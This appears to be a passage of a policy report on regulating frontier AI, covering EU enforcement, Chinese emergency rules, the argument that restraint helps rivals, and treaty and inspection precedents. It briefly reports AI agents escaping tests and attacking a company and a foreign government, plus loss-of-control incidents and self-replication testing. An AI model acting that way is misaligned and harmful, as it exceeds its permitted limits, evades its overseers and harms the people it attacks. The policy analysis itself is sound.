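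Even if the Commission wins, its usual remedies may not help much. Withdrawing a model from the European market has no effect if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that developers can also say they have shut down the model and are using another. He thinks regulators should specify what they could require instead, perhaps including limits on internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. That would address the cause more directly than a fine.

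The American government may object to European enforcement. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in comments to Euronews that Washington might treat it as an attack on American commercial interests. The EU and the United States could also give a company conflicting orders. If European inspectors demanded access to a model under export controls like those of June 2026, Anthropic would need the American government's permission to comply.

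### China's emergency planning

Chinese law requires stricter checks on some models before release than American federal law does, though mostly for other reasons. Under rules from August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment, which includes showing that the models uphold "core socialist values" (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

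China's leaders have also begun to treat AI as a possible cause of disasters. A national emergency plan from February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, President Xi Jinping called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Guidelines issued in September 2025 sort AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic monitoring of user inputs and model outputs.

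These measures mostly address harmful content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make every frontier developer keep a safety policy stating which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards. The proposal fits prevention and monitoring, the first two phases of China's existing emergency system, so officials wouldn't have to build a new one for AI.

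Some testing of Chinese models has started. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but hasn't published the results. In November 2025, a government-affiliated institute reported on 15 code-writing models from three Chinese developers and judged two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often amateurs could get complete attack code.

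In China as elsewhere, safety policies of this kind miss capabilities that nobody has named. Monitoring real use could catch some of these capabilities. But the 2023 rules cover services for the public, so they might not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Alibaba also publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, so people abroad can run them where Chinese monitors can't observe their use.

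### Whether restraint only helps a rival

Opponents of limits on AI often argue that a country that holds back only lets another country gain the capability. This argument depends on four premises.

1. Restraint slows the country that adopts it.
2. A rival will reach the same capability at about the same time anyway.
3. The rival won't restrain itself.
4. Letting the rival get there first is more dangerous than hurrying.

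Holding back a model's release mostly doesn't slow a country down, although holding back development does. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, it still had the model, and so did the American organisations it chose as partners. Withholding it also kept the capability away from rivals, because selling access to everyone would have given foreign attackers a better chance of using it.

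Whether a rival would develop a capability anyway depends on how it makes progress. Suppose the leading country is eight months ahead and adds a 30-day review before each release. If the rival works independently, the review shortens the lead by about an eighth. If the rival mostly learns from work that the leader publishes or that is stolen from it, the review delays them both and the lead hardly changes. Real rivals probably do some of each. The case that a rival would get there anyway is fairly strong for a skill like hacking, because any developer whose models get generally better at code and reasoning may produce it without aiming to.

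The evidence that China won't restrain itself is mixed. Its government already examines public AI services before release and has reasons to fear a model that nobody can control. But Zhang and colleagues describe no Chinese limit on the pace of development, and outsiders would find it hard to confirm one. A country could also pass a limit that takes effect only when its main rivals adopt a similar one. Some heads of the leading companies want to slow down together. Soares reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Dario Amodei's call in September. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then said she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss pacing.

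People who claim that hurrying is safer assume that a capability is a weapon its owner controls. That is reasonable for a model that follows a general's orders, but not for agents that escape from tests, since OpenAI's agents attacked an American company and the government of an American ally. Suppose coming second exposes a country to a 2% chance of a disaster caused by its rival, while skipping tests to come first raises the chance of its own accident from 1% to 4%. Coming first would then remove two percentage points of risk but add three.

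So the argument is a serious objection to one country alone freezing development for a long time. It gives much less reason to oppose testing, incident reports, better security or a delay of a few weeks.

### What international bodies could do

Countries would be more willing to restrain themselves if someone could check on all of them. The International AI Safety Report, produced with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, gives governments a shared account of the evidence. This helps when they disagree about facts, but the report comes out too rarely to deal with surprises. The 2026 edition, for example, appeared in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

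A standing panel can meet when incidents occur. According to the European Commission, its scientific panel on AI held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. A worldwide panel could do the same, though it would know only what developers and governments told it.

Inspectors can look for themselves, but what they find depends on where they may go, as nuclear inspections in Iraq showed. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work.

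Inspectors of AI models would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can use instruments to measure uranium's known properties. AI inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and confirm that a developer had run the tests it promised, but no instrument measures an unlisted skill. To find one, they would need time to experiment with the model. Developers and governments will resist this because the weights are so valuable.

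The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for writing the rules. It lists dangerous chemicals, but it also bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that wasn't on the lists. It was still illegal, and the member states added such agents the following year. An AI treaty could likewise list hacking and pathogens and cover any other capability that could do comparable harm. The comparison isn't perfect, because the chemical ban depends on intention, and an AI rule would have to cover capabilities that nobody intended.

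Public health has the most useful model for reporting surprises. International rules once required countries to report only a few named diseases, and SARS, which spread from China in 2002 and 2003, wasn't among them. Under a 2005 revision, a government must assess any health event against four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it may spread abroad, and it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the event meets at least two, the government must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of its assessment.

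Governments could adapt this for AI by asking whether a newly found capability is serious, was unexpected, could do harm abroad, and is likely to exist in other developers' models. The translation firm's discovery would meet at least three of these criteria, although no list would have mentioned power stations. The notice could leave out the method, as a public warning would.

Governments would often have reasons to stay silent, such as keeping a new hacking capability for their own spies or sparing a leading domestic company embarrassment. International health rules have the same problem, and governments face no real penalty for breaking them. In December 2019 the World Health Organization learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a statement on the city health authority's website rather than from China's national government.

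Even so, rival governments can quickly agree on reporting rules after a serious accident. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and a Swedish power station detected the radiation before the Soviet government announced the accident. Five months later, governments including the Soviet Union's adopted a treaty requiring countries to warn one another promptly of nuclear accidents that could affect them. An AI treaty would also have to make developers search their agents' records, because other countries could not detect a breach the way Sweden detected the radiation.
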